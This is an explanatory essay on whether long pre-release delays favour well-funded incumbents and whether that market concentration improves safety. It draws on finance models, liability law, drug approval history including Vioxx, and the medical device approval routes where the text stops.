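# Do long deployment delays favor deep-pocketed incumbents, and is that good for safety?

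## What waiting costs, and how that could affect safety

Deployment delay is the time between having a working product and being able, allowed or willing to release it. A drug company may spend years on trials of a promising medicine before doctors can prescribe it. Engineers can build a car that drives itself around a test track long before it is safe enough for city streets. Aircraft, nuclear plants and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face similar delays. During the delay, the company pays its staff and suppliers but earns little or nothing from the product.

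The first question is whether long delays favour companies with deep pockets, meaning enough money, their own or their owner's, to survive long losses. If they do, delays should tend to leave a market to a few companies, many of them incumbents that were already in that market or leading in that technology. The second question is whether such concentration makes the product safer when it is released.

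A company that can pay for ten years of losses has enough money or investor support to survive a long delay, but that doesn't show that it is careful. It can outlast every rival and then cut corners because nobody remains to compare it with. Safety also depends on external accountability, which is the ability of regulators, courts, researchers, rivals, staff and the public to learn what a company does and impose consequences. Concentration could easily make companies more careful while weakening that accountability.

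### Difficulty, rule and choice

A product can be late because it is not yet safe enough (delay by difficulty), because a regulator must approve it (delay by rule), or because the company holds it back when it could lawfully sell it (delay by choice). These overlap in practice, and a company has reasons to blame the regulator when its product isn't ready, or to call a delay voluntary when the regulator would have required it.

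A rich company can shorten delay by difficulty by buying more test vehicles and hiring more engineers, so it may both bear the wait better and have less of it. Delay by rule is harder to shorten with money, and it can reduce the number of competitors before any of them runs out of cash. *Regulatory barriers and entry into a new competitive industry* (Bennett and Estrin, 2013) models a new industry whose profitability nobody yet knows. In the model, a licence fee alone reduces both the number of first movers and the number of firms that the industry eventually supports. When bureaucratic delay is added, some entrepreneurs may buy licences as a speculation and produce only if the industry proves profitable, or wait until the first movers' results show what the market is worth.

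A voluntary delay binds only the company that chooses it. Holding back a finished product costs money, and the company may lose ground to rivals that release theirs. A long delay can therefore put the company that waits at a disadvantage, which is the reverse of the effect assumed in the first question.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a company spends $1 billion at the end of each year for T years and sells nothing before launch. Its investors require a yearly return r, the cost of capital. On launch day the last billion has only just gone out. The billion before it should have earned one year's return, the one before that two years' compounded return, and so on back to the start. In billions of dollars, the company has therefore sunk

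1 + (1+r) + (1+r)² + … + (1+r)^(T−1) = ((1+r)^T − 1)/r.

| Years of waiting | Sunk cost at 8% | Sunk cost at 25% | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5.9 billion | $8.2 billion | 1.4 times |
| 10 | $14.5 billion | $33.3 billion | 2.3 times |

Two companies each spend $10 billion over a ten-year wait, but one's investors require an 8% annual return and the other's require 25%. At launch, the second company has more than twice as much to recover. The gap then widens because investors still require their return on the larger sum. To pay it indefinitely, the 8% company needs a profit of about $1.2 billion a year and the 25% company needs about $8.3 billion. A product can therefore be well worth finishing for the first company but far too unprofitable for the second.

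Both rates are plausible. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) found that managers of large listed firms, speaking to investors on conference calls between 2002 and 2021, put their firms' cost of capital at 8.4% on average. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, require much higher returns. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and Kaplan, 2019) found an average required return of 31% among those who gave a figure. The same investors promised their own backers about 24% after fees.

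Time is already a large cost for established drug companies. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, used data on 106 drugs from ten firms to estimate that a company spends $1,395 million for each approved drug, including the cost of failed drugs. Adding a 10.5% annual cost of capital for the time before approval raises this to $2,558 million, nearly half of which is the cost of time.

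A high r can reflect a project's risk as well as a company's small size. An investor who would be content with 8% on average, but has a 10% chance each year of losing everything, must ask for 20% in the years that go well (1.08 divided by 0.9 is 1.2). Gompers and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the highest figures, since early-stage funds may calculate their returns assuming that the company succeeds. To the extent that r measures the project's risk, a rich company attempting the same project ought to use the same rate. The rest of r is due to thin funding, and there is good reason to think this part exists. Hall and Lerner's review, *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (2009), concluded that small and new innovators face high costs of capital, which venture capital only partly relieves. For large firms, it found the evidence mixed.

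A young company also has to keep raising the money. If it has a 90% chance of closing each yearly funding round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of getting through five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over ten years it falls to 35%. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, study the case in which the company has done nothing wrong. Its prospects are as good as before, but today's investors doubt that others will fund the next stage, so they decline to fund this one, and a sound company fails. Raising several years' money at the start would protect it. Investors dislike that because they want to learn a little at a time and keep the right to stop. This right is worth most when the idea is most novel, so in their model the most innovative firms are the hardest to protect. (Anyone who puts the risk of a failed round into r should not then count it a second time as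 a survival rate.)

All this favours deep pockets, but rich companies and investors are not necessarily willing to wait many years for a return. The firms that Gormsen and Huber studied put their cost of capital at 8.4% but demanded 15.7% from new projects. Part of the gap arises because many firms raise the required return to cover head-office costs; firms that counted those costs separately demanded 11.5%. Still, at 15.7%, spending $1 billion a year through a ten-year wait costs $21.0 billion once the required return is included, which is well above an ordinary cost but well short of ruinous. Firms with market power kept their required returns high as capital became cheaper, while firms facing stiffer competition mostly did not. On this evidence, the incumbents one might expect to be the most patient were slow to lower the returns they required from long projects. Venture funds are limited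 instead by their lifespan, typically ten years with a possible three-year extension, so a ten-year wait uses up most of it.

### Ways around the wait

A company that can't afford to wait may sell itself to one that can, or license its invention. The inventor gets paid and the product survives. The arithmetic then applies less to who invents products than to who releases them, and release is the stage that matters for safety. But in the model of Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, the price an acquirer pays depends on the same funding conditions that determine whether investors will continue, so a company may have to sell when prices are lowest.

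A rich company can lose its advantage if rivals can copy its work. If a leader spends ten years finding out what works and a rival can copy it in two, the rival's investment comes to only $2.25 billion even at a 25% cost of capital, against the leader's $14.5 billion at 8%. The leader's cheaper capital does not make up for the extra eight years. Patents, secrecy and know-how that outsiders cannot easily pick up protect the leader, as does a regulator who makes each follower repeat the whole approval process. Where these protections are weak, a rich company may rationally decline to go first, and the long delay favours later entrants.

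### Why richer companies might take more care

Liability law offers the best-developed reason to think a company's wealth affects how careful it is. The prospect of compensating people it injures should make a company careful, but less so if it is too poor to pay for all the harm it causes, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects safety and found that someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000.

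In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ is the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral company that must pay for every accident it causes (strict liability), but whose assets y are smaller than ℓ, minimises x + p(x)y instead, because it can't lose more than y. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

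As an invented example, suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and is 10% likely with no precautions, and each $50 million of safety spending halves that chance. A company that can pay the full $10 billion spends about $190 million, which lowers the chance to 0.7%. A company worth $1 billion spends about $24 million, which lowers it only to 7%. A company worth less than about $720 million spends nothing.

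Under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it fell short of the proper standard of care, companies have a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the standard removes their liability. With the same numbers, any company worth more than about $3.7 billion takes full care, even though it could not pay for the accident. The argument therefore supports a minimum level of assets for each company, but it gives no reason to prefer one company worth $100 billion to five worth $20 billion each. And where the harm could exceed anything a company owns, rich companies are judgment-proof too. Shavell mentions drugs with adverse effects and releases of radioactive material as harms that could exhaust the assets of large enterprises.

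Evidence from oil and gas drilling supports the theory. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required drillers to carry insurance, making it harder for them to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially, and most of the output they gave up went to larger firms with better records. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that after the rule passed in 2001, violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. The small drillers with the worst records left the market. This is good evidence that small firms had been careless because they lacked assets. It is also evidence that a state can correct the problem without waiting for small firms to disappear.

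Insurance is an imperfect substitute for wealth. It works when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and price the policy accordingly. When it can't, Shavell shows that compulsory full coverage can make matters worse, since the company no longer risks even its own assets. Minimum asset requirements have a different drawback. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that they may shut out parties with few assets who ought to be in the business. A state that requires companies to be wealthy for the sake of safety therefore helps to concentrate the market.

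Other reasons for care have less evidence behind them. A company with many products risks the sales of all of them when one goes badly wrong. A company with few rivals has less reason to race, an idea researchers have formalized in models of AI competition. And a company with cheap capital can better afford to postpone a launch. Suppose a product would be worth $20 billion if released today, and the safety team asks for another year of testing at a cost of $1 billion, payable at the end. Waiting brings in $19 billion a year from now. If the company's cost of capital is 8%, that is worth $17.6 billion today, so the extra year costs $2.4 billion. At 25%, it costs $4.8 billion. Money the company has already spent doesn't affect the calculation. A company that cannot close another funding round cannot choose to wait. Caution therefore costs a rich company less, though its board may still refuse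 to pay for it.

### Why a few companies may be harder to hold to account

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, and *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) finds that a lone incumbent can give more reliable advice than competing firms. In its model, a regulator must approve or refuse a new technology. The firms know how good each product would be, but the regulator has only their recommendations to go on. A lone incumbent recommends approval only when the new product would be better than its existing one. The regulator wants to approve in the same cases, so it follows the advice and gets the best outcome. A newcomer earns nothing without approval, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even if the product would be harmful, and its advice is therefore not very informative. As long as the regulator leans towards refusal, each extra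 rival makes society worse off.

This argument does support concentration, but much of the reassurance depends on how the model defines harm. Its harmful products are worse than the one the incumbent already sells, so the incumbent never gains by recommending them. A company that can profit from a product while strangers bear the damage has no such reason to be honest. Even in the model, the incumbent is honest only while it has no rivals. Once it has them, it keeps quiet about good innovations that would displace it. Callander and Li give the example of RCA, the dominant American radio company of the 1930s, which warned the Federal Communications Commission that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing AM stations and with early television. The warning helped persuade the commission to restrict FM. Listeners waited well over a decade for the better technology, and RCA profited when it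 came.

The RCA story looks like a clear case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. But Callander and Li show that an honest regulator could behave the same way if it had nobody else worth listening to, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has modelled a neutral regulator whose decisions favour established firms. So the fact that a regulator favours incumbents is, on its own, weak evidence of capture.

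The number of firms affects how well a regulator can check reports, as well as the advice it gets. If three or more firms report on the same technology, the regulator can pick out the one whose account differs from the rest. If two firms give conflicting accounts, it cannot tell which is lying, and if only one reports, it has nothing to compare. Callander and Li set this possibility aside because firms with nothing to gain would not bother to lobby. But a regulator that can demand reports doesn't need volunteers, so losing the third firm could seriously weaken its ability to check them.

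Large liabilities can also make a firm harder to punish. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes American fossil fuel firms whose cleanup obligations are so large that regulators hold back for fear of bankrupting them and leaving taxpayers with the bill. One insurer, Indemnity National, backs about 70% of the bonds that guarantee coal mine cleanup in West Virginia. When a large mine operator it covered laid off its workforce in 2020, the state declined to call in the bonds because it concluded that this would probably make the insurer insolvent. Pennsylvania agreed to let Diversified Energy, which owned roughly 68,000 wells across the country, plug fifty abandoned wells a year in the state. At that pace, plugging the existing ones would take about 740 years.

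These firms are large and poor, so their cases don't apply directly to a rich monopolist, which could pay its fines. A regulator dealing with the only supplier of something the public needs worries instead about who will supply it if the company has to stop. The cases do show that officials weigh the consequences of enforcement and sometimes give way. They also show that rich companies aren't always the responsible ones. Macey and colleagues report that Chevron and EQT, both well capitalised, sold large portfolios of ageing wells to Diversified, which cannot afford to clean them up. A rich company can keep its profitable assets and pass the liability for the others to a company that can't cover it.

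### What evidence would count

Good evidence that long delays favor rich companies would be competitors with comparable technology that stopped because they ran out of money, especially if a richer buyer then took the same technology to market. Finding rich companies at the end of a long delay isn't enough, because they may have had better engineers. The claim would be weaker if small companies routinely reached release on their own, or if followers overtook the company that paid for the wait.

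If companies with more assets take greater care, they should have lower accident or violation rates after adjusting for size and experience. A rule change that alters what companies stand to lose, as in Texas, would provide better evidence. A company's decision to postpone a profitable launch voluntarily is also evidence of care, and is stronger evidence if the company lost something by waiting. Evidence on whether accountability is weaker would include how outsiders learned of a fault, how long that took, whether the company had withheld something the regulator needed, and whether officials imposed lighter penalties because they had no other supplier.

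Most records of accidents and near misses start with the company involved. If concentration makes it easier to keep bad news inside, a dominant company's record will look better than it is, because a low accident count will partly reflect unreported accidents rather than care. Harms that a company cannot hide, such as crashes and deaths, are therefore better evidence than anything it reports voluntarily.

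## New medicines: small firms invent, larger firms often finish

Prescription drugs provide the longest record of delays required by regulation. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the regulator approves it. Because companies must document each trial, economists can follow thousands of drugs as they move between stages and owners.

### From laboratory to approval

A company that finds a promising compound usually patents it at once, studies it in the laboratory and in animals, and then tests it in people in three phases. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, describe Phase I as a safety test, typically on fewer than thirty people. Phase II tests safety and effectiveness on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may need several thousand. The company then applies for approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American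 regulator. It can drop the compound at any point.

*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) puts a drug's chance of approval at about one in ten and the average time from discovery to market at about ten years. DiMasi and colleagues' estimate of $2.6 billion per approved drug accounts for both the failures and the time. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026), published by a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers, reports that companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, 53 of them in the United States. Development took longer than the year before, and idle gaps between trials grew by three months. Timelines now match the longest of the past decade, while success rates have held steady.

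Trial costs rise steeply in the last phase, so a small company can often afford to find out whether its drug is promising but not to finish developing it. Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs, in 2000 dollars, of $15.2 million for a Phase I trial, $23.5 million for Phase II and $86.3 million for Phase III. Those figures come from drugs that large companies tested in the 1980s and early 1990s. Today's costs are much higher, but the steep rise remains.

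### Why a fair regulator may still favor established firms

In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules affected firms of different sizes, using British trends in research productivity as the baseline. Smaller American firms suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest firms lost only a little, and weaker competition increased their sales by more than they lost in research. The estimate depends on British firms being a fair comparison, but it is the clearest evidence in this industry that regulatory delay removed small competitors and left large ones better off.

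*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows how a neutral regulator comes to approve established firms' products sooner, so capture isn't needed to explain such a result.

In the model, every drug has a danger μ, the harm it will do to patients in each period once it is on sale. The regulator doesn't know μ. It begins with a guess that has mean m and variance s, and then watches trial results arrive. After a review of length t, in which the observed harm adds up to x, its best estimate of the danger is

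(m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²),

where σ² measures how noisy the trials are. Its remaining uncertainty, 1/(1/s + t/σ²), shrinks as the review goes on.

Approval brings the regulator a benefit A, which is larger when more patients want the drug. It also brings the harm μ in every later period, which totals μ/δ if the regulator discounts the future at rate δ. A regulator that knew μ would therefore approve any drug with μ below δA. One that doesn't know μ waits until its estimate is some way below δA, because Carpenter assumes that a recall cannot repair the damage to the regulator's reputation from approving a dangerous drug. If it would accept a known harm to 100 patients a year, it might require an estimate of 70 or lower early in the review and 95 or lower much later, when it has less left to learn.

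Carpenter then supposes that some firms are more careful than others, so a drug's danger depends partly on the drug and partly on its maker. The regulator can learn about the maker only from that firm's earlier drugs. The variance of the maker's part is 1 for a newcomer and 1/10 for a firm with nine approved drugs and no others under review. The regulator therefore starts the familiar firm's review with less uncertainty, needs a smaller margin, and approves sooner. This can happen even if the familiar firm's safety record is somewhat worse than average, as long as the review is fairly short.

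Carpenter's proof leaves out an effect that can work against familiar firms. The more certain the regulator is at the start, the less each new trial result changes its estimate. An unknown firm with an unusually safe drug benefits from the regulator's uncertainty, because good results shift the estimate more. Familiarity should therefore help most when the starting estimate is already close to acceptable.

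Large firms have another advantage in the model if they are first to treat a disease. The benefit A depends on how many patients still have nothing to take. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures 40% of those who remain ill. The first drug helps 40,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400. The regulator is in the greatest hurry over the first, and the second would have to cure more than two-thirds of patients to earn the same urgency. (This leaves out drugs that the regulator expects soon, which lower the benefit of approving the current one.)

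Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the prediction about first drugs on 1,080 medicines that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA eventually approved. Later arrivals did take longer to approve, and a standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's order of arrival was associated with 3.6 more months of review. This pattern depended heavily on characteristics of the disease and hardly at all on those of the firm. One would expect that from a regulator responding to patients, so it is evidence against capture.

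The effect is small compared with a ten-year wait, and it helps the first firms to arrive, whatever their size. (The economist Ariel Stern found that, among medical devices, pioneers wait longer than followers.) Carpenter thought in 2004 that the early arrivals were usually large companies, but that is now doubtful.

### Inventing, launching and selling up

According to IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025), small companies originated 43.5% of the new drugs launched worldwide between 2005 and 2009 and 65% of those launched between 2020 and 2024, or 58% excluding drugs launched only in China. Small companies here are roughly those that spend less than $200 million a year on research and sell less than $500 million of medicines. They also took more drugs to market themselves, filing the application for 126 of the 273 new drugs (46%) launched in the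 United States between 2020 and 2024. Small drug companies are among IQVIA's customers, and it describes them favorably, but anyone can check who filed an application.

Development takes as long now as at any time in the past decade, yet the small firms' share has gone up, which doesn't fit a simple story in which long waits favor rich firms. Firms in the industry that Thomas studied had far fewer ways to pay for the wait. Among the cancer drugs that Guedj and Scharfstein followed, small firms already had a partner for 62.5% of their candidates when Phase I began. In such an alliance, a large company typically helps pay for the trials in return for the right to sell the drug if it is approved.

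Others sell the whole company, often after the hardest work is done. Over the past decade, 176 small companies launched 197 new drugs in the United States. By the institute's count, 69 of the companies, about four in ten, kept their drug and carried on as they were. Larger companies bought 58 for a total of more than $171 billion, including the $39 billion that AstraZeneca paid for Alexion. Another 21 licensed their drug to a larger company. The remaining 28 went through some other change, and some of them failed. This matters for safety because side effects often appear only after years of wide use, and by then the company responsible for monitoring them may be a large one that had no part in the early trials.

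Guedj and Scharfstein ask why a scientist would found a company if an established firm could develop the drug more efficiently. They answer that some founders prefer to keep control of the company and bear the wait, because a founder who sells an early idea can't write a contract that rewards every later discovery it leads to.

A company may also buy a drug to stop its development. Suppose an established company earns $100 million from its own medicine. A start-up's rival drug would earn $80 million and take $60 million of the established company's profit, and the remaining trials would cost $30 million. The start-up would make $50 million by finishing the drug. If the established company owned it, the company would lose $10 million by finishing it, because the new drug would reduce profit from the old one. The established company would therefore do better to buy the start-up for, say, $55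 million and stop the trials, which is less than the $60 million it would lose to the rival drug. The start-up's owners would also gain, because they would make only $50 million by finishing the drug themselves.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this behavior in the histories of more than 16,000 drug projects. They called an acquisition overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same kind of condition by the same mechanism. Projects bought in overlapping deals were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than projects whose buyers had no such drug. Before the purchase, development had proceeded similarly in both groups. The drop was concentrated where the buyer had the most to lose, which was where it faced few competitors and where its own patent had a long time left.

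They also tested innocent explanations. The result holds for targets that had only one drug, so it doesn't seem to come from buyers keeping the best of several projects and dropping the others. Hiring the scientists also seems an unlikely motive, since only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive. Overlapping deals also cluster just below the value at which American law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate conservatively that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year.

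The Federal Trade Commission, one of those authorities, described such a case. Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug, which it sold as Acthar for rare conditions including infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, but did not develop it.

On these figures, at least nine in ten acquisitions were not of this kind, and the prospect of a sale may encourage people to start drug companies. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't conclude whether the overall effect on society is good or bad. But none of the killed projects stopped because the drug was unsafe. Patients lost an alternative to the established medicine, and doctors lost a comparison that might have revealed its faults.

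### Does money make a drug company more careful?

Whether a company abandons a weak drug is a good indication of how careful it is. Continuing trials of a drug that should be dropped puts patients' health at risk and wastes their time, as well as investors' money. Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature firms with early-stage ones, which had revenues under $30 million and usually only one or two drugs in development, and divided the early-stage firms by how much cash they held.

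| Type of firm | Drugs entering Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The cash-rich early-stage firms moved three-quarters of their drugs into Phase II, but almost none of those drugs went further. In these firms' Phase II trials, an average of 4% of patients had some tumor shrinkage, compared with 6% for early-stage firms as a whole and 12% for mature firms.

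Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a small model. Shareholders should want a company to run a Phase II trial if the expected payoff, minus the cost of the trial, is at least what the company would get by stopping now and selling the compound. The managers of a one-drug company have an extra reason to continue, because if they stop they may lose their company and much of the value of their expertise. Suppose a $40 million trial has a 10% chance of a $300 million payoff, and the compound is worth nothing if the company stops. Continuing loses $10 million on average, but managers who value keeping their company at $15 million will do it anyway. Outside investors will refuse to fund such a trial, so the managers can run it only if the company already has enough cash.

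Managers at a mature company also like their projects, but senior people choose among many and have no special reason to protect a bad one. This discipline comes from having other projects to fund. Money seems to have made matters worse when a company had nothing else to spend it on.

The evidence has some weak spots. Mature firms may simply be better at running trials, which is how earlier economists interpreted their higher success rates. The gap in tumor response is not statistically significant in the simplest comparison, though it is in some of the fuller ones, and one success in 31 could easily have been three by chance. The early-stage firms might have been gambling on more novel drugs or larger markets, but Guedj and Scharfstein found little difference in novelty, and the few drugs these firms launched sold less than those of mature firms. Small firms in alliances advanced their drugs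 about as often as those on their own. Firms' attachment to their only product may also persist, since the institute's 2025 figures still show lower success rates for small companies, although simpler and faster trials make these companies more productive overall.

The study does not show that small firms released dangerous medicines. Drugs still had to pass Phase III trials and FDA review, and regulators approved 8.5% of those that early-stage firms had moved quickly into Phase II, compared with 28.6% for mature firms. The burden fell on patients in the trials.

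Krieger and colleagues found a more favorable effect of money. They measured a drug's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of all earlier candidates. Novel drugs made up 56% of large firms' pipelines and 47% of smaller firms'. A standard-deviation increase in novelty was associated with a 24% lower likelihood of approval and a patent worth about 10% more.

To test whether money was the cause, the researchers used the introduction of Medicare Part D, which expanded prescription coverage for elderly Americans and made some existing drugs more profitable. Between two firms that sold the same share of their drugs to the elderly and had the same average patent life remaining, the one whose longest patents were on its drugs for the elderly got the larger windfall. Firms with larger windfalls developed more novel drugs, for patients of all ages, but no more imitations of existing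 ones. The effect was strong among public companies that had held little cash beforehand and absent among those that already had plenty. The extra money thus let firms that had been short of cash take more scientific risk. Neither this study nor the cancer study is evidence that richer companies look harder for side effects.

Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* that other developers learn more from novel drugs than from imitations, and that firms avoid novel drugs more when competition is strong or when they discount the future heavily. This is a point in favor of concentrated markets, but it concerns innovation rather than safety.

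### Waits that even rich companies refuse

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that large companies tend to avoid the fields where trials take longest, which suggests that a long wait requires more than deep pockets. They give the example of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company funded a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread. The National Cancer Institute, a government body, funded the other trial, which took eighteen years because it tested a treatment for early cancer, and those patients live much longer.

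Developers must usually show that a cancer drug extends life, so trials take longer when patients are healthier. Across all cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011, Budish and colleagues counted nearly 12,000 open to patients whose cancer had spread, about 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not spread, and about 500 aimed at prevention.

Early cancer might just be a harder scientific problem, so the researchers made two further comparisons. For some cancers, the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for death. In those cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. The researchers also found that longer trials deterred private funders considerably more than public ones. All six approved ways to prevent cancer had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

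Patents are part of the explanation. A patent lasts twenty years from filing, so a company that files at the start of an eighteen-year trial has two years of protection left when the trial ends, before any extension the law allows. The other part is impatience, which also appeared in the high returns large firms demand from new projects. Budish and colleagues could not determine which mattered more. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long waits. Required delays evidently favor rich companies only up to a certain length, beyond which a drug needs government support or a quicker test. A quicker test is also risky, because a drug can improve what the test measures without helping patients live longer.

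### Review deadlines and later safety problems

The obvious way to help small companies is to shorten the regulator's part of the wait. Congress tried this in 1992, when it let the FDA collect fees from drug makers in exchange for meeting review deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Congress shortened the standard deadline to ten months in 1997 and left the deadline for urgent drugs at six.

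In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline later had more safety problems. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter conceded that they had missed four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected result for 1993 to 2005: 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that extending the data to 2007 raised the figures to 20% and 9.7%.

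The percentages rest on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful would change the ratio noticeably. A drug may also reach the deadline because its evidence was worrying to begin with. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used more data and confirmed that decisions pile up just before deadlines. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, who was an economist at the FDA, disputed the link between these decisions and later safety problems. A different study, summarized by the Cato Institute (2021), found that drug agencies also bunch their approvals at the end of the month and the year, and estimated the implied loss at $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year. Rushed reviews probably let some dangerous drugs through, but the size of the effect remains in dispute.

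The arrangement also made the FDA depend on drug companies for money. By 2008 their fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. The criticism came from professors who could obtain and count the approval dates and warnings, and whom the FDA could not overrule.

Outsiders can do that only if companies report what they find. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post the results on a public register, usually within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of Oxford University checked 4,209 trials whose results were due, and reported in 2020 that 41% had met the deadline and 64% had posted results at all. Sponsors that ran many trials complied far more often than those that ran few, and companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. This gives some support to the idea that size makes sponsors more careful.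 Large sponsors have departments to file the forms. But filing a result on time is easier than drawing attention to an unwelcome one.

### Vioxx

Merck was one of the largest drug companies in the world when the FDA approved its painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. *News Briefs* lists Vioxx among the drugs that the agency approved at its deadline. Merck designed Vioxx to avoid the stomach bleeding that older painkillers could cause. To prove this advantage, the company ran a trial called VIGOR on about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, giving half of them Vioxx and the other half an older drug, naproxen.

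Merck received the trial results in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but several times as many heart attacks. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, emailed colleagues that the heart problems were real and that he thought they came from the way the drug worked. Publicly, Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. The *New England Journal of Medicine* article that November gave heart attack rates of 0.4% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen. It left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients, which Merck said had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.

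Merck had given the three cases to the FDA, and the FDA put its own analysis online for a public meeting in February 2001. In August 2001 the cardiologists Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol used that material in an article that warned of the risk and called for further trials. A month later the FDA reprimanded Merck for playing down the heart attacks in its marketing. The agency and the company did not add the finding to the label until April 2002. In 2003 Vioxx still brought in about $2.5 billion.

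A Merck trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon finally decided the matter. This time the comparison was with a placebo, and heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about twice as common on Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, more than four years after VIGOR. David Graham, an FDA safety officer who had been studying the records of a large health insurer, later estimated with colleagues that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

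Few companies could have afforded two such trials. Merck paid for the research that exposed the danger of its own drug, and when the evidence became undeniable, it stopped selling the drug without being ordered to. But for four years its wealth had also paid for a sales campaign that a small firm could not have mounted, and Merck never ran a trial mainly to measure the drug's risk to the heart.

Merck's ability to pay mattered most after the withdrawal. American plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of what they win, so tens of thousands of claims against a solvent company gave them reason to spend years on its internal files. Their work made public the Scolnick email and evidence that some of the VIGOR article's authors had known of the three missing heart attacks well before publication. That evidence led the journal to publish a formal expression of concern in December 2005, five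 years after the article. If Merck had been bankrupt, patients would have received little money and far fewer documents would have become public.

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx claims. In 2011 it paid another $950 million to settle government charges over its marketing of the drug. The 2007 settlement was less than two years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level. Merck was rich enough to pay for all the harm it might cause, so in Shavell's model it should have taken full care. But that model assumes that a company pays for every accident it causes, and it is hard to prove what caused a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis. Merck won most of the cases that went to a jury, often by arguing that the plaintiff would have had the heart attack anyway.

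## Medical devices: measuring the delay that new kinds of device face

A drug company knows roughly what evidence the regulator will want, because nearly every drug goes through the same three phases of trials, but the maker of a new kind of implant often doesn't know. Surgeons can put a device into the body in hundreds of ways, many of which need their own kind of trial, and the regulator may still be deciding what to ask for when the application arrives. Devices are therefore useful for measuring how much going first delays a company, and how much of the company's wait helps patients.

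### Approval in the United States and Europe

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, had injured several thousand women. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* describes two main routes to market. High-risk (Class III) devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, normally need premarket approval, which requires the company to run clinical studies and provide evidence that the device is safe and effective. Under the lighter 510(k) route, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

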